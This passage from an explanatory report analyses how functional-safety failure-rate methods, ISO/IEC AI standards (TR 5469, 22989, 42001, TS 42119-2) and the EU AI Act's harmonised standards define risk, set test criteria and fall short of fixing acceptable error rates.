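One alternative is to count a model's errors in tests and convert them to an hourly rate. A camera system that processes 10 images a second handles 36,000 an hour. If every misread image were a dangerous failure, even the loosest SIL 1 limit would allow only one error in 3.6 billion images. Lohn made a similar calculation in 2020, when the best image classifiers, which have since improved, got more than 1 image in 100 wrong on a standard test. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) makes the same point with a classifier that fails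 once in 100 million images, which would be unusable in a car whose target is once in a billion.

A real system would combine several images, which makes the target look much easier to reach. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses an emergency braking system that has to recognise a sign. It assumes that the detector has a constant probability of missing the sign in each image and that each miss is a random failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector misses the sign in 1 image in 10 and the system brakes if it detects the sign in any of 5 images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all 5 is 1 in 100,000. But if 1 sign in 10 is faded and the detector always misses those and no others, the chance is 1 in 10. Testing on single images would give a 10% miss rate in both cases.

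The paper acknowledges this difficulty. It describes the detector as deterministic and systematic, and treats consistent failure as the worst case. The remedy used for the press doesn't work here for the same reason. A second actuator helped because only 5% of failures had a shared cause, but two copies of one model will usually make the same mistake on the same image, so the second copy adds almost nothing.

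The random model is reasonable if engineers define the inputs the system will meet and draw test images at random from them. The error rate can then be valid because the randomness comes from the inputs, not the detector. However, the rate depends on both the model and those inputs. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in clear weather and 20 in 1,000 in fog. The same detector misses about 1.2 in 1,000 in a city with fog 1% of the time and 6.7 in 1,000 in a city with fog 30% of the time. Conditions affect relays too, but a data sheet can list the temperature, voltage and number of operations behind a relay's failure rate. Nobody has a comparably short list for street scenes, let alone for the questions people ask a chatbot.

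*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) goes further and calls hardware techniques inapplicable to learned models. One reason it gives is that counting random failures does not uncover the design problems behind systematic ones, which seems right. Another is that models behave non-deterministically, which is true of most chatbots but not of a typical image detector. Even for a chatbot, non-determinism matters less than it seems, because sending one request 1,000 times gives a failure rate for that request. The larger problem is that other users will send different requests.

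### Bringing AI into the family

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 Technical Report, describes how developers might use AI in safety functions without relying on failure rates alone. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the text. ISO and IEC took the AI terms from ISO/IEC 22989:2022 and most of the safety terms from IEC 61508-4. This left them with two definitions of "risk", the one in Guide 51 for functional safety and "effect of uncertainty on objectives" for organisational risk management. They kept both, labelled each with its field, and stated that the word has the functional safety meaning from clause 5 onward.

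The report defines tolerable risk less carefully, basing it on "the current state of the art", whereas Guide 51 bases it on the current values of society. A self-driving system as good as any on the market might meet the report's definition while causing more deaths than the public would accept.

The report sorts AI components into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I components with existing functional safety standards. Class II components need additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III when ISO and IEC published the report. One system can contain components from several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely Class II or III.

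A second scale, from A to D, describes how the AI is used. Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system, Level B covers AI used only to develop one, and Level C covers AI that affects a safety function indirectly. At Level D, the AI is isolated so that it cannot affect the safety function. There is an accepted way to use a Class III component only at Level D, which is also the only level where a model may keep learning while in use. The classification does not set failure rates.

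Engineers can still use the numerical targets when a conventional safeguard surrounds the AI, an arrangement the report also covers. For example, a learned model might steer a warehouse robot while a separate laser scanner cuts the power if somebody comes within a metre. If the scanner would stop the robot whatever the model did, an engineer can add up the failure rates of the scanner, the relay and the brake and leave out the model. This method requires a danger that a simple sensor can recognise. Such a sensor can easily measure distance, but no comparable device can tell whether a chatbot's answer would help somebody make a weapon.

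Ladkin questions whether the account of AI in the ISO and IEC report is general enough. The report describes a model that holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm that uses it, for instance to make a prediction. In an experimental NASA aircraft, however, a neural network helped produce the commands that moved the controls. Part of this objection assumes that prediction is the only output, but Ladkin accepts that the report gives it only as an example. Ladkin also points out that courts may treat such a report as evidence of good practice, even though it contains no requirements.

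ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned Technical Specification, is intended to set requirements. According to the proposal in *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, from the UK standards body BSI, existing general standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. BSI reports that a joint working group from the AI committee SC 42 and the IEC functional safety committee SC 65A is writing the specification. The two committees are thus drafting one text from the start, whereas the machinery committees tried to merge two finished standards.

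ISO/IEC TS 22440 began as a single document. That project ended on 6 May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's record for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, and ISO/IEC registered Part 1 the same day. Part 1 will contain the requirements, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes it as intended for use with applicable functional safety standards. Part 3 gives examples, and comments on its committee draft closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440* (2026), a notice for a 30 June webinar by a member of the working group, describes the specification as still a draft whose content could change.

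The safety consultancy exida (2025) expects the next edition of IEC 61508 to include the content of TR 5469 as requirements. Guide 104 could then oblige IEC's sector committees to use that content, but ISO's committees would again be free not to. Mariani's *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (2023) already listed separate AI safety documents for road vehicles and aircraft, along with others from IEEE and the German body VDE.

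The vehicle committee has moved fastest. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024, and BSI notes that it drew on TR 5469. Engineers use ISO/PAS 8800 alongside ISO 26262. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that a conventional component still comes under ISO 26262 even when it is part of an AI system. Developers pass safety requirements down from the vehicle to the AI system, but may have to adjust them if the AI system cannot meet them. The car can remain as safe if a radar or another conventional part takes over some of the work. If nothing does, the developer has only changed the requirement to match what the model can do.

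In October 2026 ISO registered a project for a vocabulary part of the 8800 series, to keep terms consistent across its other parts. A company that sells the same camera system to factories and car makers will also need those terms to agree with ISO/IEC 22989 and IEC 61508-4.

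## The international AI standards for vocabulary, management and testing

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, has worked in much the same order as the machinery committees. It published its vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022, followed by risk guidance and a management-system standard in 2023 and a testing specification in 2025. Standards New Zealand's *A constructive approach to AI* (2023) explains that if general standards fix the concepts, committees working on particular subjects can all use the same terms. It calls the vocabulary and a companion standard on machine learning "central cogs for the rest". The management standard cites the vocabulary normatively, while the testing specification only copies terms from it. Neither the management standard nor the testing specification limits how often a model may fail.

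### What the vocabulary defines

ISO/IEC 22989 has no normative references, so a committee that cites it does not take on obligations from other documents. The Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), contains the corrected version of December 2025. The standard's terms cover AI in general, data, machine learning, neural networks, trustworthiness, language processing and computer vision. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) lists a price of 0 Swiss francs, so the complaint about the cost of machinery standards does not apply to this one.

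Some entries apply directly to tests. Test data, for example, is "data used to assess the performance of a final model" and, according to a note, does not overlap with the training data. If a developer trains a chatbot on web pages that include 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, only the other 700 are test data for that chatbot. A laboratory that reports a score on all 1,000 departs from the definition.

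Other entries are too broad to support a test. One defines an AI agent as an automated entity that "senses and responds to its environment" and acts to achieve its goals. A thermostat arguably fits this definition, and so does a program that spends a day rewriting a company's software. A committee that wanted to limit what agents may do unsupervised would have to add its own conditions.

The definition of artificial intelligence causes a different problem. SC 42 defines it only as a discipline, the "research and development of mechanisms and applications of AI systems". ISO and IEC expect a definition to be able to replace its term in a sentence, but substituting this one turns "AI risk", a phrase used throughout the management standard, into the risk of a field of research. The management standard has no separate entry for "AI risk", so readers have to guess what it means, and most will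 guess that it means risk from AI systems.

ISO/IEC 22989 gives safety little attention. Its introduction lists safety among the properties on which people might compare AI products. The chapter on trustworthiness has headings for robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability, explainability, predictability, transparency, and bias and fairness, but none for safety. SC 42 may have seen no need for a safety heading because Guide 51 already defines the word. But ISO/IEC 22989 does not cite Guide 51 as a normative reference, so it does not require readers to use that definition.

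### How the documents cite one another

The reference clauses of four documents show how far the vocabulary reaches.

| Document | Subject | What it contains | Normative references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | Vocabulary | Definitions and explanations | None |
| ISO/IEC 23894:2023 | Risk management | Advice | ISO 31000:2018, ISO Guide 73:2009, ISO/IEC 22989:2022 |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Management system | Requirements for an organisation | ISO/IEC 22989:2022 |
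| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025 | Testing | Requirements and advice for testers | ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2 and 29119-3 |

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management, and follows it clause by clause. CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), the European edition, often states only that the general guidance applies. Its additions are advice, such as keeping an inventory of where an organisation develops or uses AI. Its reference clause uses the standard wording that cited content "constitutes requirements", but because the document offers only guidance, the references in practice serve to define its terms.

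The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the text of ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an organisation to write an AI policy, set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and assess and treat the risks it finds. The organisation must also assess the possible consequences for individuals and societies, and audit itself. The standard mentions the risk guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, only in notes, so a company can earn a certificate without following it.

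Even the link between the management standard and the vocabulary is ambiguous. The management standard's reference clause cites the 2022 edition of the vocabulary by date, but the next clause adopts the terms "given in ISO/IEC 22989" without a date. Once SC 42 amends the vocabulary, two auditors could disagree about whether the new terms apply.

ISO/IEC 42006 applies to bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) describes it as adding to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The final draft from ISO/IEC (2025) has clauses on conflicts of interest, liability and the technical competence of auditors. These rules should make audits more consistent across certifiers, but companies' risk criteria can still differ.

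ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, a structured list of properties that an AI system might need, such as robustness. The list helps testers avoid overlooking a property, but somebody still has to decide how much of each property is enough. The testing specification suggests, but does not require, using the model as one basis for a checklist of risks. SC 42 is probably revising it, since a committee agenda on the Bureau of Indian Standards website includes a work item under that number.

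### Two meanings of "risk"

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the effect can be good or bad. In Guide 51, risk combines the probability and severity of harm, so it is always bad. The technical report on functional safety and AI kept both meanings and labelled each with its field. SC 42's other documents handle the word in three ways:

- ISO/IEC 23894 uses the ISO 31000 meaning. CEN-CENELEC includes a note warning that standards define "risk" in significantly different ways and that this often causes confusion.
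- ISO/IEC 42001 shortens the definition to "effect of uncertainty". A note leaves each organisation to adopt a view of risk that suits its context, and offers Guide 51's definition as one possibility.
- ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 starts from Guide 51 but replaces "harm" with "a negative event".

The differences appear in a company's risk register, the list of risks it keeps. This example is from a hypothetical company about to launch a medical chatbot.

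| Entry in the register | ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Guide 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales exceed the forecast | Risk | Not a risk | Not a risk |
| A competitor launches first | Risk | Risk | Not a risk |
| The chatbot recommends an overdose and a patient dies | Risk, if it affects the company's objectives | Risk | Risk |

Suppose the company estimates a 50% chance of losing the race at a cost of €4 million, an expected loss of €2 million. It also estimates a 1% chance of a fatal overdose with damages of €20 million, an expected loss of €200,000. Testers who work through the register from the largest figure down will start with whatever threatens the launch date, whereas a register that followed Guide 51 would list only the overdose.

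ISO/IEC 42001 offers some protection against this, because a company must consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself, but it doesn't specify how to weigh them against each other. One of its notes refers to the amount of risk an organisation is "willing to pursue or retain". That wording makes sense in ISO 31000's terms, since a business can pursue an uncertain gain, but a business wouldn't set out to pursue harm. European officials have objected to this focus on the organisation's own objectives and asked for separate standards.

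Departments can interpret the same risk threshold differently, each with support from a definition in an international standard. For example, a board might approve a limit on "high risks" with commercial losses in mind, and a test team might apply the same limit to injuries.

### What a management certificate covers

Auditors who certify a company to ISO/IEC 42001 examine how it manages AI, including testing. Under one of the standard's reference controls, A.6.2.4, the company defines measures for verifying and validating its AI system and specifies criteria for their use. The accompanying guidance suggests setting acceptable error rates and release criteria, and evaluating the system against them.

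The company chooses the figures. It can also leave out reference controls if it justifies doing so, although an auditor would probably challenge a developer that left out testing. Under the guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a company whose system misses its criteria should reconsider or manage the deficiencies of the system's intended use, its performance requirements and the way the company deals with effects on people. The company may therefore respond to a failed test by changing the pass mark.

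Two companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could each have a medical chatbot that gives harmful answers to 5% of a set of test questions. If one company has set a limit of 10% and the other 1%, only the first company's chatbot passes. The second company could restrict its chatbot to booking appointments, retrain it, or document a reason for raising the limit to 6%, and any of these could be consistent with keeping its certificate. The companies may not even have counted the same thing, because ISO/IEC 42001 does not define a harmful answer.

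A buyer therefore can't infer a test result from the certificate. The certificate is still useful, because a certified company should have written down its criteria and kept records, which the buyer can ask to see. SC 42 had little choice but to leave out pass marks, because ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size and type, and no single error rate would suit both a hospital and a company that recommends films.

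Certification of AI systems themselves is at an earlier stage. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), which works on rules for measuring instruments, reports in *International Standards on AI* that ISO/IEC 42007 was still a draft in October 2026, with comments open until 3 November. The standard will offer a framework and guidance for designing certification schemes for AI systems, but each scheme will still need its own requirements and tests.

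### What the testing specification requires

SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), with SC 7, the ISO and IEC committee on software engineering. This is why both of its normative references are general software-testing standards. The specification requires testers to follow the test processes in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2, document their work as ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3 specifies, and choose suitable treatments for the risks that testing can address.

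Testers first identify the risks, estimate the likelihood and consequences of each, rank them and choose tests to match. For instance, if the medical chatbot might become less accurate as patients begin asking about new drugs, testers could repeat the original model tests at intervals after release. For AI, the specification adds two stages to the usual testing sequence. After checking individual pieces of code, testers examine the data behind the model and then the model itself before testing how the parts work together.

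This could make testing much more orderly, and an outsider could follow the records from a risk to the test that addresses it. But it does not supply an acceptance criterion. Model testing checks that the model "performs acceptably within the intended context of use", without a figure for what counts as acceptable. The clauses on techniques include coverage measures, but these show how much testers have examined rather than how well the system did, so a team could cover every category of medical question and find harmful answers in all of them.

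This specification copies 27 of its 46 definitions from ISO/IEC 22989:2022 and declares changes to only two of them. Copying keeps the wording stable if SC 42 later revises the vocabulary, much as a dated reference would, but it can also introduce errors. The entry for "hyperparameter", a setting that developers choose before training, refers readers to entry 3.3.6, which does not exist in the specification. The number was almost certainly copied with the text.

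The two ISO/IEC definitions of "AI model" create a more serious problem. The testing specification defines it as a "machine-readable representation of knowledge", while the draft amendment to the vocabulary defines it as a "model used in an AI system". A newly trained model that its developer has not yet built into any product meets the testing definition but arguably not the draft one, and developers often test for dangerous abilities at this stage. The specification came out in November 2025, the same month voting on the draft closed.

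The 42119 series also covers verification and validation in Part 3. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Part 8, the most relevant to chatbots, covers systems that generate text from text prompts and includes its own definitions and requirements.

The management and testing standards therefore have no binding link between them. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a company to test according to ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which came out two years later. Testers who follow that specification do not have to use the risk criteria their company set under ISO/IEC 42001. In machinery, by contrast, the standard for each type of machine has to connect its tests to the hazards they address. The two laboratories that disagreed about the chatbot could both follow SC 42's documents, and so agree on what counts as test data, but still report 10% and 0.8%.

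### Whether a general vocabulary can keep up

Critics of the definitions-first approach can point to the delay in defining generative AI terms. SC 42 published its vocabulary four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to DIN's *Information technology* (2025), the German project for an amendment on generative AI began on 24 May 2024. Voting on the international draft closed in November 2025, and the ISO/IEC catalogue lists 17 March 2027 as the European edition's publication date. If that date holds, the amendment will have taken almost three years, and European readers will have waited more than four and a half years after the first edition for an official definition of a large language model.

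The draft, which national bodies such as SIST (2025) have reprinted in full or in part, adds 17 entries. The entry closest to a general-purpose model is "foundation model", an AI model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks "in one or more domains". A model that handles many tasks within radiology could qualify, so the term covers more than the large models behind popular chatbots. Most of the other entries, such as "transformer", "token" and "diffusion model", describe how generative systems work.

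None of the 17 entries defines a dangerous capability or adds to the 2022 definition of an agent. The draft describes AI alignment as ensuring that the use and outcomes of AI systems match human values and expectations, but this description appears in the explanatory text on societal impact, not in the list of terms. If a developer promises to stop when a model reaches a dangerous level of skill in biology, the vocabulary does not help it decide when that has happened.

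SC 42 has responded to new technology mainly by adding to the vocabulary. Besides the two amendments, ISO/IEC have registered a separate part for healthcare terms. Amendments leave the existing entries in place, so standards that cite them remain usable while the committee drafts new entries. Committees writing lower-level standards can also write a definition when they need it, as in Part 8 of the testing series, which does so for generative systems.

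The testing specification gives some support to this approach. It uses 25 definitions from a vocabulary more than three years old, with no declared changes, which suggests that basic terms such as "training data" and "prediction" go out of date slowly. But these are mostly terms for building and running a model. Safety testers disagree about the words "harmful", "dangerous" and "safe", and a faster amendment process would not help with those unless SC 42 decided to define them.

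### A chain with five layers

Some of the gaps are outside SC 42's control because it cannot pass laws or run certification schemes. In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) propose a sequence of layers that includes both laws and certification, and they assign responsibility for each layer.

| Layer | Main owners |
|---|---|
| Laws, regulations and policies | Governments and multilateral organisations |
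| Standards | Standards organisations |
| Standardised assessment procedures | Standards organisations |
| Standardised assessment tools and metrics | Academia, researchers and industry |
| Certification | Developers and auditors |

Fairness is the main example of this layering. A law requires AI systems to be fair, a standard sets out what fairness involves, a procedure describes how to assess it, tools carry out the assessment, and certification confirms the result. Each layer is narrower and more detailed than the one above.

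The most useful addition is the distinction between procedures and tools. A procedure for testing a chatbot might require laboratories to grade every answer for harm. The tool would be the AI judge and its instructions on what counts as harm. Laboratories could follow the same procedure and still get different results because they gave their judges different instructions. In this framework, researchers and companies mainly own those instructions, so a standards body that wants comparable results would have to involve them or set some rules for the tools.

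However, the framework has no layer for vocabulary or risk thresholds. It also lists ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 as standards that set detailed requirements for AI systems, although neither does.

Agarwal and Nene apply the framework to AI fairness, where laws and standards already exist, and to the reporting of AI incidents, where most countries have neither legal duties nor agreed categories. The gaps they identify include assessment procedures, reporting mechanisms and certification processes. For fairness, they also draw on an Indian standard for assessing and rating AI systems, written by the engineering centre of the telecommunications department where Agarwal works. These cases show that the framework can be used to sort existing documents and identify what is missing, but they do not test whether laboratories agree more often when every layer is in place.

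In this scheme, a government would first define a word such as "fair" or "safe" in legislation. Standards committees would then have to work from that definition, even if their own vocabulary already defined the word differently.

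## Taking definitions from the law: the European standards for the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines terms such as "risk" and sets out what high-risk AI systems must achieve. The European Commission asks standards bodies to supply the technical detail. This approach establishes whose safety must be protected and gives every company the same basic vocabulary. It doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, and the standards are taking much longer to write than the Commission planned.

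### The case for legal definitions

Defining some of the terms in AI safety standards involves political choices. Engineers can count how often a recruitment program rejects qualified applicants, but they have no special authority to decide whether losing a chance at a job counts as harm. The committee behind ISO 12100 limited harm to injury and damage to health, which makes sense for machinery but would leave those applicants out. The AI Act covers them because it protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Unlike a standards committee, the lawmakers who made that choice can be voted out.

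A legal definition also applies to everyone. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company adopt its own view of risk, but the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, which closely follows Guide 51. A company that sells a high-risk system in Europe cannot use "effect of uncertainty" instead to show that it complies. If a company and a regulator interpret the definition differently, a court can decide which interpretation is correct.

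Lawmakers can write quite specific definitions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, bans certain AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, limit the ban to realistic depictions of identifiable people. They exclude cartoonish images, and edits that enhance an existing picture without exposing more of the body. Two laboratories testing an image generator would probably agree on most of the images that count, but they would agree less about what counts as a "harmful response".

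The two laboratories could still disagree about whether the generator passes. If misuse is foreseeable, its provider (the company that puts the system on the market) needs safeguards that prevent banned images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, but the recitals don't give a figure for what is sufficient. Both laboratories might find that the generator produced a banned image in 3 of 10,000 attempts to misuse it, and only one might consider that rate low enough.

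Lawmakers can also get a definition wrong. An AI component of a product such as a lift or a machine counts as high-risk if it is a "safety component" and the product requires an independent assessment. According to the amending law, the Act's original definition of "safety component" was too unclear for providers to apply and risked making too many systems high-risk. The recitals now explain that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. A camera that stops a forklift truck when somebody steps in front of it has a safety function, but software meant only to plan faster routes for the truck does not, even if a bad route could take it through a crowded aisle. This is clearer, but it gives providers some control over whether a system has a safety function, because they state its intended purpose.

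Correcting a legal definition can be faster than correcting a technical one. The Commission proposed the amending law in November 2025, and the EU published it eight months later. SC 42's amendment on generative AI is on course to take almost three years. But the lawmakers were working against a deadline in the Act, and the Act itself took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

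### From a legal requirement to a presumption of conformity

The Act's most detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems, which could do significant harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives AI for critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement as examples. Standards for these systems go through seven steps, most of which the European Commission describes in its guide to the process:

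1. The Act sets essential requirements. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure.
2. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, which identifies the legal requirements that the standards should cover.
3. JTC 21, the two bodies' joint committee on AI, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend meetings but do not take part in the drafting.
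4. CEN and CENELEC put each draft out to a public enquiry, which their members normally follow with a formal vote.
5. An annex maps the legal requirements to clauses of the standard.
6. The Commission assesses whether the standard reflects the Act accurately. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.
7. Providers that comply with the cited standard gain a presumption of conformity.

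The presumption shifts the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator suspects that a recruitment program keeps inadequate logs. If the provider followed a cited standard on logging, the regulator has to show that the logs fall short of the Act. A provider that used its own method would have to show that its logs comply.

The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, so following the logging standard would not help a provider whose program was inaccurate. A recital in the European Commission's revised standardisation request makes this limit explicit and allows for citing part of a standard.

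The annex makes it easy to trace a clause to the law, much like the table that CEN provides for machinery standards. It might show, for example, that clause 7 supports Article 14 on human oversight. But it does not show whether a word has the same meaning in the standard and the law. Someone has to compare the two texts, and the Commission's assessment is the main opportunity to do so.

The Act, whose text Springlex reproduces, also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards are late, do not comply with the request or neglect fundamental rights. If a standard is late, the Commission should first consider whether its technical complexity caused the delay. This fallback matters to the case for legal definitions because without it, the Commission could reject a bad standard but would have nothing to replace it with.

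### Risks to people and products

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, gives the fullest account of what the standards should contain. Its 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, argues that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects individuals.

In an invented example, a recruitment program screens 50,000 applicants a year and wrongly rejects 1,000 of them, mostly because of career gaps. Its provider expects 10 complaints a year at a cost of €5,000 each, and fixing the program would cost €200,000. If the provider considers only its own finances, the risk is €50,000 a year, and it might reasonably put off the repair. If it assessed the effect on people instead, it would count the 1,000 applicants unfairly denied a chance at a job each year.

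A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could still give the repair low priority, because the standard lets the company weigh the applicants' interests against its own.

The JRC also wants standards to deal with both products and organisations, and to cover a system from its first design to its monitoring and modification after sale. Certification would then provide some evidence about what a company sells, in addition to showing that the company is well run.

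The JRC also says that standards must contain requirements clear enough to verify. A document that contains only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, which rules out ISO/IEC 23894, the international risk guidance. But the JRC warns against a large number of abstract requirements, which would burden providers without telling them what to do.

The JRC accepts that standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It says standards should instead require providers to show that their chosen metrics and thresholds are appropriate and serve the Act's objectives.

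This would still rule out some misleading tests. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 applicants have career gaps and account for 900 of the 1,000 wrong rejections.

| Applicants | Number | Wrongly rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a career gap | 5,000 | 900 | 18% |
| Without a career gap | 45,000 | 100 | 0.2% |
| All | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2% |

A provider that reported only the overall rate of 2% would hide a rate of 18% for one group. If the purpose is to protect individuals from discrimination, the provider would have trouble justifying the overall rate as its only metric. The law then helps determine what to measure, even though neither the law nor the standard sets an acceptable rate.

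The same reasoning led the European Commission to ask for a new quality-management standard. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. The Commission decided that the goals and definitions of the existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, do not match what the Act requires. The JRC reached the same conclusion, but found some relevant clauses that a European standard could cite.

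The Commission wrote both the proposal for the Act and the request for standards, so neither it nor the JRC is an independent judge. But their main point about definitions is easy to confirm, since the Act and ISO/IEC 42001 define "risk" differently. Even "quality" has a different meaning in the European standard. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that it means compliance there, so a product that pleased its customers but broke the law would be of poor quality.

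### The planned standards

The Commission requested standards on ten subjects. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's quality and standards portal, lists the main documents that JTC 21 has written or is writing. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft. The last column follows the JRC's account of what a standard on each subject should do.

| Document | Subject | Article of the Act | Job |
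|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Organise the company so that its products comply, including after sale |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Record the events needed to trace problems |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Explain the system and its limits to those who use it |
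| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Let people supervise the system and override it |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Protect the system from attacks, including those specific to AI |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Measure and manage bias |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | 10 | Control the quality and origin of data |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | – | Check that a system complies, using competent assessors |

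The three parts of prEN 18229 form what JTC 21 calls a trustworthiness framework.

For the recruitment program, the provider would start with risk management and identify unfair rejection as a risk to applicants' rights. Under the data and bias standards, it would check whether the training data includes enough successful employees with career gaps. The logs would record each rejection, and the instructions would warn employers that the program is less reliable for applicants with such gaps. A recruiter would be able to overrule the program. Cybersecurity measures would make it harder for an outsider to tamper with the training data. The quality management system would make somebody responsible for each of these tasks, and an assessor would check the results.

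Most of this depends on the first step. If the provider never identifies career gaps as a source of risk, the data team has no particular reason to look for them, and the instructions will not mention them. The JRC therefore wants the data standard to explicitly account for the risks the provider finds under the risk standard. It also asks the committees to coordinate cybersecurity with data quality and robustness. Even if the standards were perfectly coordinated, providers would still have to decide which levels of risk are acceptable, because prEN 18228 does not set them.

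Coverage of accuracy and robustness is more scattered. The Luxembourg data sheet lists a European draft on evaluating computer vision, an international draft on language systems and an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Its selection of major JTC 21 projects includes no general standard on either subject. A provider whose system predicts equipment failures from sensor readings might find little that applies directly.

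The request also leaves out the Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The standards cover a recruitment program built on such a model, but not the model itself. The model's developer can follow a voluntary code of practice that the Commission has endorsed, but doing so does not give a presumption of conformity.

JTC 21 is writing a Technical Report, CEN/CLC/TR 18347, about these documents. According to *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a page from StandICT.eu, an EU-backed programme for standards experts, the report will describe how the standards relate to one another and to the Act, and give an overview of key terms. It will contain no requirements or guidance and will not support a presumption of conformity.

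The overview was still a draft in July 2026, when CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, so JTC 21 is writing it alongside the standards it describes. Machinery has a similar explanatory report, ISO/TR 22100-1, but ISO published the current edition long after ISO 12100 had fixed the terms. Because JTC 21 is working on everything at once, if it notices that the risk and data drafts use a term differently, the drafters still have time to change one of them. But the overview cannot require them to do so, and after publication a correction would have to wait for a revision. In the European system, the Act, not the overview, fixes the terms, as ISO 12100 does for machinery.

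### Delays and new deadlines

The Commission adopted its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline. In the second quarter of 2025, the Commission adopted a new request with a later deadline, according to a Council of the EU timeline. The JRC had already reported that committees were struggling to agree on which standards to write and what each should cover.

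In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts for information and final comments. If a draft did well in its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote.

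Skipping the vote saves time but removes a chance to fix mistakes. CEN and CENELEC will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. Even if somebody points out during the enquiry that a draft uses "risk" in two ways, the first edition could still appear with both meanings. The Commission could refuse to cite that edition, but this would cause the kind of delay the measures were meant to avoid.

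EN 18286 was the first standard to be approved, in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. It was published in July, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Between publication and citation, companies could buy and follow the standard, but doing so gave them no presumption of conformity.

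The other standards in the table were still under development in July 2026, about five months before the boards' target date. Each had to complete a public enquiry before publication, and the Commission must then assess each one before citing it. Even if CEN and CENELEC publish the whole set by the end of December, most of the legal benefits will come later.

Lawmakers have meanwhile given companies more time. The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for systems built into regulated products a year later. In late 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the start dates to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, according to law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The leasing industry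 federation Leaseurope lists these as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products.

Fixed dates seem the better choice. Under the Commission's proposal, a private committee could have postponed a public law by working slowly, and companies that disliked the law would have had a reason to prolong the drafting. But if the standards are delayed again, providers will have to comply without them.

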